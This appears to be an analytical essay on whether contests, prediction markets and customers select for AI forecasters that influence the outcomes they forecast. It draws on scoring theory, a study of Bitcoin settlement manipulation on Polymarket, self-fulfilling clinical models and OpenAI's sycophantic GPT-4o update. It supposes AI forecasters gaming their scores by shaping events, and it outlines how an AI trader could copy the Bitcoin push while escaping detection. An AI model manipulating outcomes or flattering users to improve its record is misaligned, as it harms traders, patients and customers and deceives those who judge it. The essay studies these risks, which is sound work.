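Srinivasan and colleagues prove that, under a broad range of assumptions, honest reporting can be an equilibrium in a contest that scores forecasters against the true probabilities. They also prove that scoring against a less noisy standard makes the best forecaster more likely to win. These results motivate WOMAC but don't prove that honesty is the best strategy under it, because WOMAC scores forecasters against a combined forecast, which only estimates the true probabilities.

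Earlier proposals encouraged honesty by adding randomness, for example by holding a lottery on each event and giving better forecasts a better chance of winning. The number of questions needed to identify the best of n forecasters grows as n log n with such a lottery, but only as log n in an ordinary contest with honest entrants. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no major competition that has used these methods.

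WOMAC would also penalize entrants for secretly causing a surprise and forecasting it, instead of rewarding them. If everyone else gave the event a 5% chance, an entrant who caused it and forecast 1 would lose about 0.90, instead of beating the market price by about 0.90.

But WOMAC's theory assumes that forecasters make independent errors, and on ForecastBench many of them see the same market price. If most entrants stayed close to that price, the combined forecast would too, and WOMAC would reward copying the market price even more than the current scores do.

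## Do markets reward traders who influence events?

Markets reward traders who influence events if doing so costs less than they win and other traders don't fully anticipate the influence. The best evidence comes from Bitcoin contracts on Polymarket in 2026, where a small group of traders apparently moved the price of Bitcoin to win their bets. There is no comparable evidence about AI traders.

On a prediction market, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Nobody has to pick the winners, as someone does with a leaderboard. Traders who buy contracts that are too cheap grow richer, and their later trades affect prices more. In the Price equation, wealth takes the place of successors, and transmission is nearly perfect as long as traders keep their methods.

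### The market selection hypothesis

The market selection hypothesis, the idea that markets favour accurate traders, began as a claim about firms. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, quote Armen Alchian's 1950 argument that profitable firms survive, and that it doesn't matter "through what process of reasoning or motivation" they succeed. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could therefore treat firms as though they maximised profits, even if no manager did the calculation. Alchian's point matches the selection argument's premise that selectors don't consider how a system earned its score. Friedman's argument leaves open whether the surviving firms aim at profit, just as the weak conclusion leaves open whether influential forecasters aim at their score.

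In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasts, arguing that traders who consistently forecast better than average would accumulate wealth and that their trades would bring prices closer to true values.

Much later, Sandroni (2000) proved in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are eventually driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any economy with complete markets, where people can trade on every possible outcome. There, a trader's survival depends only on patience and beliefs, not on attitude to risk.

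Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two factors in a survival index:

survival index = ln β − D.

Here β is the trader's discount factor, which measures patience, and D is the relative entropy, which measures how far the trader's expected logarithmic score falls below that of someone who knows the true probabilities. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually vanishes from the market. For example, a trader who assigns a probability of 0.9 to events whose true probability is 0.8 has a D of 0.044. A rival who knows the true probability will take over the market if both are equally patient, but the first trader can keep up if the rival spends about another 4% of its wealth each round.

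The hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, overoptimistic traders push asset prices so high that accurate traders prefer to spend their money now, and save too little to survive in the market. The hypothesis can also fail when new traders arrive. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) models a market in which accurate traders die before their better beliefs have made them rich, and people who were right in the past set the price.

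The proofs also assume that traders don't affect outcomes. In Blume and Easley's model, events follow a fixed "true" probability distribution, and accuracy means closeness to it. If a trader can change that distribution, the theorems don't establish which traders survive.

### From wealth to scores

A simple betting rule makes it possible to work out what happens when a trader does influence events. In 1956 John Kelly described how to bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. On a prediction market, a trader who gives an event a probability p can follow Kelly's rule by spending a fraction p of its wealth on contracts that pay if the event happens and the rest on contracts that pay if it doesn't. If the trader has wealth w and the first kind of contract costs m, then

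wealth if the event happens = w × p/m

wealth if it doesn't = w × (1 − p)/(1 − m).

For two such traders, A and B, the price m is the same and cancels, so A's wealth relative to B's changes by a factor of p_A/p_B if the event happens and (1 − p_A)/(1 − p_B) if it doesn't. These factors are likelihood ratios, and their logarithms are the differences between A's and B's logarithmic scores. Over many rounds, the trader with the better total logarithmic score therefore gains on the other.

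*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that the market price in this model is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth. The paper also simulates 100 traders with fixed beliefs. After an event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who gave it a probability of about two thirds.

In the table, A always forecasts 0.9, as in the earlier examples. A and a rival start with equal wealth, and the event happens exactly as often as expected over ten rounds.

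| Rival's forecast | Event's probability | Expected log change in A's relative wealth, per round | A's wealth divided by the rival's after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.51 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.8, because A moves it | +0.15 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8, because A moves it | −0.04 | 0.64 |

Without influence, A is almost bankrupt after ten rounds. Against a rival who keeps forecasting 0.5, A breaks even if it raises the event's probability to about 0.73. If it raises the probability to 0.8, it becomes more than four times as rich as the rival. But A loses to a rival who foresees the influence, as it does on a leaderboard.

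These wealth formulas hold regardless of what causes the outcomes. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market price's total logarithmic loss is never much worse than the best trader's, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) uses a similar model, in which a trader whose relative entropy is lower than everyone else's ends up with all the wealth. When A moves the event's probability to 0.8, A's relative entropy is 0.044, compared with 0.193 for the rival, which forecasts 0.5. A therefore ends up with all the wealth, although its forecast was much further than the rival's from the event's original probability.

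This assumes that A can influence the event regardless of its wealth. If A can influence the event only through the market price, it must already be rich to gain from doing so. Suppose the event's probability moves three quarters of the way from 0.5 towards the price. When A and the rival at 0.5 are equally rich, the price is 0.7 and the event's probability rises to 0.65, so A loses wealth relative to the rival. A gains on the rival only if it holds more than about 78% of the wealth. An overconfident trader with this kind of influence couldn't grow from a small share of the market, but it could keep a dominant position.

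A trader who acts on the event directly gains most by causing an unexpected outcome, as under relative scores. A small trader who secretly guarantees an event priced at 5 cents can multiply their money by 20, while guaranteeing one priced at 95 cents earns about 5%.

### Moving Bitcoin's price to win a bet

On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched five-minute contracts on the price of Bitcoin. Each pays $1 if Bitcoin finishes at or above its starting price, and a new one opens every five minutes. Until August, the result depended on a single reading at the close from a feed that combines prices on many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could try to win by buying or selling Bitcoin itself in the final seconds.

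In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for signs of this on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. They compared trading before any of Polymarket's short Bitcoin contracts existed with trading during the new contract's first eight weeks. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period, measured relative to the rest of the period, was 50% higher after the launch.

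Two further patterns suggest that the extra trading was meant to change the result. First, it was concentrated in close contests. The late jump in trading was about 3.9 times as large when the contract's price was between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end as it was in other periods. Second, Bitcoin's price move partly reversed within the next ten seconds, by about a quarter in the close contests and a tenth in the rest, whereas news about Bitcoin's value would have had a more lasting effect.

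Dai and colleagues then picked out the periods that traders were most likely to have manipulated. For each period, they divided the net trading in the last ten seconds by the typical amount for a ten-second stretch earlier in the same period. They labelled the tenth of periods with the highest ratios, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. The ratio in these periods was at least 16. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

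| Market's probability for the favourite, ten seconds before the close | Underdog's wins in normal periods | Underdog's wins when late trading pushed its way |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

About half of the pushes went against the favourite, even when the market gave it a chance of at least 90%. That fits the incentive to cause surprises. But the win rates alone don't show intent, because a large sale just before the close makes it more likely that the price will fall, whatever the seller's reason. The reversals and the concentration in close contests are better evidence of intent.

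Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the burst of trading at the end of the five minutes is innocent hedging. A dealer who has sold many contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises might buy Bitcoin as protection. But when one side is almost certain to win, a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value, so the dealer has little to hedge. Dealers' exposure also builds up over the whole five minutes, while the burst comes only at the end.

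Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could also calculate who profited. Of about 243,000 wallets that traded the contract, they labelled 821 as manipulators because each had traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated periods and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the manipulated periods, and market makers, who continuously offer to buy and sell, lost $0.6 million.

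The $8.2 million probably overstates what manipulators earned. Dai and colleagues chose the wallets for their profits in the same periods, so, as the researchers acknowledge, some owners may have been lucky or well informed. Lucky traders would also tend to break even in the other periods. The Binance data include the size and direction of each trade but don't identify the trader, so they can't show that the owners of these wallets placed the late orders.

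A rule change on 14 August provided a further test. Polymarket began settling the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the settlement price only a sixth as far. In the 79 days before Polymarket began using averages, the late jump in trading was 3.3 times as large in close contests as in others. In the 79 days after the switch to 60 seconds, there was no detectable difference. Traders had apparently stopped pushing the price in close contests, where doing so had been profitable.

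Profits fell too. Dai and colleagues applied the same criteria to the 79 days before the change and found 921 wallets that had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods. After the change, the same wallets made $8,000 in such periods. This is weaker evidence than the change in trading, because wallets chosen for lucky profits would also have earned little afterwards.

Influence was profitable in this market, but it doesn't seem to have spread. The share of periods above the original threshold for manipulation was about 10% in both the contract's first eight weeks and the 79 days before the change. Under the selection argument, that share should have grown if successful manipulators reinvested their winnings or attracted imitators. They may already have been manipulating as often as was profitable. Once manipulation stopped being profitable, most of them left. Only 323 of the 921 wallets traded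 the contract after the change, though some owners may have moved to new wallets.

### Candidates, journalists and insiders

Other cases are less well documented. In April 2026 Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, banned and fined several political candidates for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases*. A candidate could profit by betting on losing and then withdrawing. But the fines show only that candidates bet on events they could influence, not that they changed the outcome to win their bets.

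Bettors have also tried to influence the information that settles a bet, which can win the bet without changing the event itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* mentions people who threatened journalists to make them cover up information that would have made the bettors lose, and says such cases are rare.

Insider trading differs from influencing events because it exploits knowledge. An insider's forecast is closer than the market price to the event's existing probability, while a trader who influences the event moves that probability towards their own bet. The insider would have won the same bet even without affecting the event. NPR reported in May 2026 that campaign staff had made thousands of dollars by using private polls to bet on their own candidates. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes insider trading on prediction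 markets as rampant.

A trading record can't easily separate traders who predict events from traders who influence them, because both profit by buying contracts that turn out to have been underpriced. One person can also do both. An official who bets on a military strike because it is already planned then has a financial reason to oppose cancelling it. Insider trades can also make the insider lose money, since the target of a planned strike may notice unusual bets and prepare, and the attackers may then call it off.

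### Prices, costs and investigators

Traders who expect manipulation can protect themselves. Dai and colleagues cite laboratory experiments from 2006 in which other traders discounted manipulators' biased orders, so prices stayed accurate. They also cite a study that found real attempts to manipulate prediction markets moved prices only briefly. But these manipulators were trying to make the price misleading. Someone who changes the outcome faces less resistance, because traders who push the price back toward the event's old probability will lose money.

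Prices can also adjust to expected influence on outcomes. Suppose everyone knows that one trader completely controls an event and will choose whichever result pays more. If the price were 10 cents, the trader would buy the contract, make the event happen, and multiply its money by ten. At 90 cents, it would bet against the event and prevent it, for the same return. The price should therefore settle near 50 cents, where either bet would only double the trader's money. Contracts at that price would pay off about half the time, so the price would be accurate on average, but readers would learn almost nothing from it.

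Dai and colleagues' theoretical model of the Bitcoin contract gives a similar result. The more often manipulators push the price, the more Bitcoin dealers discount late orders, and the less each push achieves. A manipulator still profits, but does best by pushing only some of the time. The discounting also hurts ordinary buyers of the contract, because it moves the closing price slightly against them and they do nothing to offset this.

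Cost is a stronger limit for most events. Kelly's formulas assume that a trader can buy any amount at the current price, but large orders raise the price, and there is little to win in a thin market. Influencing the Bitcoin contract was cheap by comparison. Typical net trading in the manipulated periods was about $18,000 per ten seconds, so a push 16 times as large is about $290,000. If a trader lost 0.1% by buying that much Bitcoin and selling it again, the push would cost $290. If the trader also held 10,000 contracts on an underdog, bought at 10 cents each for a total of $1,000, those contracts would pay $3,400 on average at the 34% win rate in the table.

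A longer contract makes this harder, because Bitcoin's price has more time to move further than a single push can reverse. Polymarket's 15-minute contract used the same settlement rule, but it raised trading in the last ten seconds by only about 7%, and the price didn't reverse detectably afterwards. Few people could change an election or a central bank's decision for a few hundred dollars. But as markets grow, it becomes more worthwhile to spend heavily on influencing events. Monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, and the cost of changing an event doesn't necessarily rise with the amount people bet on it.

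Elections may be cheaper to influence through the market price. Rajiv Sethi, an economist who studies prediction markets, told NPR that they can become self-fulfilling, because a candidate who seems to be losing may do worse as a result. A trader could buy contracts to make a candidate look stronger, but would profit only if voters or donors responded strongly enough to make up for the inflated price the trader paid.

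Platforms also investigate suspicious trading. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Polymarket had a team of 16 and a system that produced hundreds of alerts a day about election bets. NPR reported that the team had investigated dozens of cases and Polymarket had referred at least two to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator. Kalshi tries to block campaign staff listed in federal election records, but at least one staffer told NPR they had got around the block.

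These systems seem better at catching insiders than at catching people who influence events. A platform can check a trader's name against a list of campaign staff, but it can't easily see what the trader does elsewhere. Polymarket's international site also allows anonymous trading, although the company says it has always been able to identify possible suspects. NPR reports that the regulator has done little to police prediction markets and has mostly left that to the companies.

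US law requires listed contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", but changing a contract can take time. Polymarket's five-minute contract had traded for almost six months before the company first replaced the single closing price with an average. It announced the change on 30 July, a month after Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study.

### AI traders in 2026

AI systems already make large profits on prediction markets. A start-up founder told Astral Codex Ten that their AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another company, FutureSearch, was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on the market's overall direction. It had also beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

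Luck is an unlikely explanation for the Kalshi result, which multiplied the original stake by about 57,000. If every contract had been fairly priced, no betting strategy would have had more than about a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. One lucky success would be unsurprising only if tens of thousands of traders had gambled as aggressively.

A profit this large also doesn't require influence. AI traders can bet on hundreds of markets a week. If the system placed 200 bets a week for 30 weeks and reinvested its winnings, its wealth would have needed to grow by a compound average of only about 0.2% per bet. This figure is rough because many bets would have overlapped, but it shows how a small advantage in accuracy or speed can build up. Astral Codex Ten identifies the start-up Preseen as the company behind the Kalshi profits, and there is evidence of Preseen's skill outside the markets, since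 its system beat every human in a Metaculus tournament on financial questions.

The founder didn't expect to multiply the money by the same factor again, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi, and similar systems had begun to compete for the rest. Market selection therefore favours a successful trader only until its bets become large enough to correct the prices it exploits. A trader with more money than it can bet profitably might then have a stronger reason to consider influencing events.

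Astral Codex Ten describes AI traders but doesn't report that any of them influenced an outcome. The closest claim is Mantic's view that its customers' trades probably have a small effect on markets, but an effect on prices doesn't show that anyone changed the result of a bet. The wallets that Dai and colleagues studied also don't settle whether AI traders have influenced outcomes, because a wallet's record doesn't show whether a person, a simple program or an AI model was trading.

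An AI trader could copy the Bitcoin strategy with existing abilities if it had accounts on Polymarket and a cryptocurrency exchange and permission to trade on both. It wouldn't have to persuade anyone or publish a forecast. To detect the strategy, an investigator would have to match the trader's Polymarket bets with its exchange orders, and only the bets are on a public blockchain.

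## Do developers and customers select for influence?

Developers mostly choose between versions of a forecasting system by testing them on past questions, where influence can't improve a score. Customers are more likely to reward influence, because they may act on a system's forecasts and later judge it by how accurate those forecasts were. The clearest example comes from medicine, where researchers conducting an honest study could approve a prediction model that shortens patients' lives. There is no documented case of a commercial AI forecaster winning customers by influencing the outcomes it forecasts.

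The table follows a system from its first tests to its replacement.

| Stage | Usual evidence | Can influence improve the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Building and comparing versions | Past questions | No, because the outcomes are fixed |
| Public tournament | Live questions | Slightly, if anyone reads and acts on the forecasts |
| Trial with a customer | Forecasts the customer may act on | Yes |
| Renewal of the contract | The system's record since the purchase | Yes |
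| Retraining | Outcomes since the last version | Indirectly, because earlier forecasts may have shaped those outcomes |

### Backtests and live tests

Developers use backtests because a live test can take months or years, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out. The start-up Mantic describes a typical process in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*. Mantic trained a model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, whose answers it knew but the model didn't, and then tested the model on new questions from a 2025 tournament. It used the same tournament to find the best combination of five forecasts: two from its own model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. No forecast could have changed an answer, so neither the training nor the choice of models rewarded influence.

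A backtest can reward memory instead of skill, because a model's training data may include the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) measures this problem as how much a backtest understates the error the model would have without leaked information. Instructing the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to forecast as if the outcome were unknown.

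The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of asking, as if in 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026. A backtest run before then could include the question only if she had already died, so a forecaster that knew backtests use only resolved questions could infer that the answer was no.

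These flaws are a good reason to prefer live tests, and the Metaculus review cautions against trusting claims of superforecaster-level accuracy that rest on backtests alone. But a live test can reward influence if people act on the forecasts. A developer can avoid both problems by forecasting live questions and keeping the forecasts secret until the answers are known.

Comparing a system's live score with its backtest score might reveal influence, since only the live score can reflect it. However, leakage improves the backtest score, so the two effects could cancel out. The scores may also differ for other reasons. *FinForesight* (2026), a financial forecasting benchmark, says it is still unclear whether even carefully controlled backtests reflect live performance in finance.

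### An accurate model that harms patients

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's chance of an outcome, such as surviving for six months. Hospitals often use them with a treatment threshold, as in Hudson's intensive-care example. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model used this way can harm patients while still distinguishing well between those who live and those who die.

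In their set-up, each patient has one feature with two possible values, such as a fast-growing or a slow-growing tumour. Before the hospital adopts the model, doctors treat either every patient or none. Researchers fit the model to the records from that period, and the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same.

The main example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital that has been treating everyone decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

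Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the first group, 70% survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. In the second, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. The model therefore predicts 70% for the first group and 50% for the second, and the hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival rate is above 60%.

Studies of such models usually report the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of survival to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

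| Period | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survivors out of 200 | AUC | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 70% | 50% | 120 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| With the model | 70% | 30% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| With the model retrained | 70% | 30% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

After the hospital starts using the model, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model ranks patients better because the gap in survival between the two groups has doubled. The Brier loss doesn't change. The forecast for fast-growing tumours is now wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04, but the outcome has become more predictable, which subtracts 0.04. (The exact match is a coincidence of these numbers.)

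Nobody in this example is trying to manipulate anything. The model's probabilities were accurate for the patients in the records, and the study honestly reports the model's later performance. But the study measures how well the model predicts deaths when it should measure whether using the model causes them.

A second hospital could use the same model in the opposite way, giving radiotherapy only to patients with fast-growing tumours. This would also halve the number of treatments, but 120 of its 200 patients would survive and the AUC would stay at 0.60. A buyer who compared the two hospitals by AUC would choose the first hospital's harmful policy.

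van Amsterdam and colleagues show that this problem is fairly general. If a treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, then reserving it for patients with a good prognosis never lowers the AUC, however accurate the model was to begin with. Taking the treatment away from patients with a poor prognosis widens the gap between the groups by harming the worse-off group. Giving a new treatment only to patients with a good prognosis widens it by helping the better-off group. The AUC rises in both cases, so a buyer can't interpret the increase without knowing whom doctors treated before.

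A helpful model can also look worse after deployment. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. Doctors previously treated neither group but now give the high-risk patients a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups have become more alike. A hospital might drop the model if it relied on the AUC, but would probably keep it if it relied on the Brier score, which improves from 0.165 to 0.145 as heart attacks become rarer. The choice of measure therefore affects which kinds of influence help models stay in use.

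### Would a calibration check catch the harm?

A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, half of the patients with a predicted 50% chance of survival should survive. In the radiotherapy example, only 30% of them survive once the hospital uses the model, so a calibration check would show that something had changed.

But it wouldn't show whether the change was good or bad. The heart-attack model also loses its calibration, because patients with a predicted risk of 40% now have a risk of 20%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on the old records stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group of patients, either the treatment doesn't change or it has no effect. The proof is that if the same prediction is correct for a group before and after deployment, the group's outcomes can't have changed.

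A buyer who required calibration at both stages would therefore reject every model that changed outcomes, including those that saved lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues report that, in practice, researchers check calibration much less often than measures such as the AUC.

Retraining makes the harm harder to see. Once researchers refit the radiotherapy model to the new records, it predicts 30% survival for fast-growing tumours. This prediction is a fixed point, since the hospital still withholds treatment and 30% of these patients survive. The model is now calibrated, and its Brier loss has fallen by 0.02 to 0.21, an improvement about as large as the one Turtel and colleagues got from training. A buyer who saw only the recent data would have no reason to suspect that the hospital once kept more of these patients alive.

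*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loop involving ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. In its hypothetical case, a model gives patients with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital denies ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. Even if ECMO improves, the hospital never finds out whether it could save such patients.

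This matters for the inheritance premise of the selection argument. Even if a developer copied nothing from the first model when building the second, the second would still learn the lower survival rate that the first one caused.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prognosis. Both methods require records of which decisions the model affected. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* explains that predictions can obstruct learning even when they don't change the outcome. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, they can't learn from the death whether the prediction was right.

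The best test is to give the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compare how their patients fare with how other patients fare without it. In the radiotherapy example, 60% of patients would survive without the model and 50% with it. But such trials are expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues warn that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends.

None of this establishes how often harmful models pass their tests. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used simulated data, in which the problem arose without extreme treatment effects and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover only a single binary feature and hospitals that had treated everyone or no one. However, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) cites some evidence from real care that self-fulfilling predictions in resuscitation decisions affected survival.

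Regulators and guidelines don't reliably require anyone to examine how a model's predictions affect outcomes. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the monitoring plans of the US and European medicines regulators concentrate on how well models predict. Balcarcel and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to say how predictions might affect later outcomes.

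### How customers choose AI forecasters

Customers for AI forecasts in 2026 include hedge funds, companies and governments. Preseen's co-founder told The Straits Times that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy. Mantic provides a large American company with scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars.

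Published records are a large part of the sales pitch for forecasting systems. South Park Commons, an investor in Preseen, lists Preseen's tournament results and trading profits and notes that other people keep the scores. It calls this "the only kind of evidence that matters here". An independent record is better evidence than a company's own claims, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts affected the events.

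Astral Codex Ten suggests that on controversial questions, people could trust whichever method best predicts the answers on a forecasting benchmark. If AI forecasters disagreed, people could follow the one that wins the others' money on prediction markets, or use the market price. Following the winner would give one forecaster a much larger audience, and so more influence over later events. That influence could help its predictions come true and so maintain its good record. Using the market price would avoid relying on any single system.

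Customers who act on forecasts create a more direct problem, because their decisions can give a biased forecaster a better score than an honest one. Astral Codex Ten predicts that businesses will ask AI forecasters how much money a new product line will make before they start it. Suppose a company has ten possible projects, each with a 60% chance of success, and cancels any project with a forecast below 50%. An honest forecaster gives each a 60% chance, the company goes ahead with them all, and the expected Brier loss is 0.24. An overly pessimistic forecaster gives each a 10% chance, and the company cancels them all. If the company counts cancelled projects as failures, the pessimist's loss is 0.01.

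The pessimist's record looks almost perfect, although the company has lost about six projects that would have succeeded because of its forecasts. A careful customer would leave cancelled projects out of the score, but could not then test the pessimist's forecasts. Partial responses are harder to exclude, because if the company cuts a project's budget in response to a forecast and the project fails, the failure counts as an ordinary outcome.

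Conditional forecasts, such as a project's chance of success if the company funds it fully, fit these decisions better. The main AI forecasting companies offer them, but it is unclear how good these forecasts are. Astral Codex Ten reports that around November 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. For a customer, a good record on ordinary questions may therefore be weak evidence of how good the conditional forecasts are, and those matter most for a decision.

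Influence can also improve a system's track record without changing the events it predicts. Many US cities have bought systems that predict where crime will be high. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* explains that police send extra patrols to those places and then record more crime there, even if no more crime takes place. A department that checked the predictions against its own crime reports would overestimate their accuracy.

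These cases require customers to believe the forecasts, which they don't always do. Astral Codex Ten's author asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The author's movement was putting money and effort into such a treaty, and the author did not give up on it. If its supporters had stopped, the treaty would have become less likely and the low forecasts would have looked slightly better.

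Hedge funds also limit a forecast's influence in one way, by keeping it private, because it is worth more to them if nobody else has it. But their own trades can move prices towards the forecast, and a question about next week's price might settle before that effect fades.

### When users approved a flattering model

A developer can select for influence over the people who judge its product, as a case from outside forecasting shows. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

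OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares reactions, people seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

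Users approved of the model partly because of the behaviour that made it worse, much as the radiotherapy model's AUC was good partly because of the deaths it caused. In both cases, the people choosing the model saw a good result without finding out what had produced it.

The parallel is imperfect because training also contributed. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably amplified the problem, so the launch decision approved a trait that training had already encouraged. Training a forecaster only on past questions would not encourage it to influence events.

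OpenAI also corrected the mistake quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and began restoring the old version on Monday. It later promised to block launches over concerns about behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Developers can therefore learn to look beyond a score, at least when the problem is visible in the product itself. Flattery is visible in ChatGPT's answers, but a forecaster's influence isn't visible in the probability it gives.

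### What limits selection for influence?

Developers release few versions, so most developers may never have an unusually influential one to select. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If one version in 100 were unusually influential, a developer that tried five live versions a year would have about a 5% chance of trying an influential one that year. This is a strong objection to the claim that selection within a single company favors influence.

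It is weaker for customers choosing from the whole market. A field of 173 bots, the size of Metaculus's spring tournament, would have about an 82% chance of including at least one influential system. Entry is also cheap. The Hindustan Times reports that the winner of the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 was a bot that one person built in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But a bot with no customers has almost no influence, however unusual its forecasts are.

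Developers also weaken selection by frequently replacing their base models, the general-purpose models on which forecasting systems run. The Metaculus review estimates that good prompts, search tools and other additions improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in base models. A developer that kept an old base model for a year would probably lose that whole advantage, so developers have a strong reason to switch. Of 39 bot makers surveyed in autumn 2025, 34 were using a leading model.

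Switching models removes the old model's tendencies, such as overconfidence, but can leave the prompts, the rules for combining forecasts and the audience unchanged. A company that cancels every project with a forecast below 50% will probably do the same with the next model's forecasts.

Besides a good score, customers may also want forecasts that are useful, lawful and easy to understand, and these preferences could count against a manipulative system. When Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, FutureSearch included an explanation and 212 sources with its answer. Such explanations help customers catch careless reasoning, but they don't necessarily reveal influence. For example, the radiotherapy model could truthfully report that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, without mentioning its own influence on the outcome.

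Explanations may even increase influence. Hindustan Times notes that they help persuade decision-makers to take a forecast seriously. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* lists other reasons people rely on predictions, including the forecaster's reputation and other people's reliance on the same prediction. Like the confident tone in the earlier example, these can both attract customers and make them more likely to act on a forecast.

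A concern for lawful conduct is more effective against deliberate manipulation than against unintended influence. A hedge fund has good reason to avoid a forecaster that bribes officials or rigs prices. But an overly pessimistic forecast of a project's success is ordinary bad advice, and the forecaster may not know that the forecast affected the result.

The risk of exposure should also discourage deliberate influence. A company that sells forecasts depends on trust, and a customer who discovered that it had rigged an outcome would probably leave. This deterrent works only if someone can detect the influence. Forecasters can also lose trust without doing anything wrong. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a self-defeating forecast, such as a pandemic warning that people heed, can make the public trust the next one less.

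Unintended influence is especially hard to detect, because a customer normally sees only what happened after acting on a forecast. The customer could test for influence by withholding a random half of the forecasts from its decision-makers and comparing how often the events happened in each half. If the forecasts raised the probability of events from 50% to 80%, a difference of two standard errors would appear with about 18 questions in each half. If they raised it only to 55%, the customer would need about 800 in each half. At four questions a week, that would take almost eight years, and the developer would have replaced the system many times by then.

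## Does selection for score produce a system that aims at its score?

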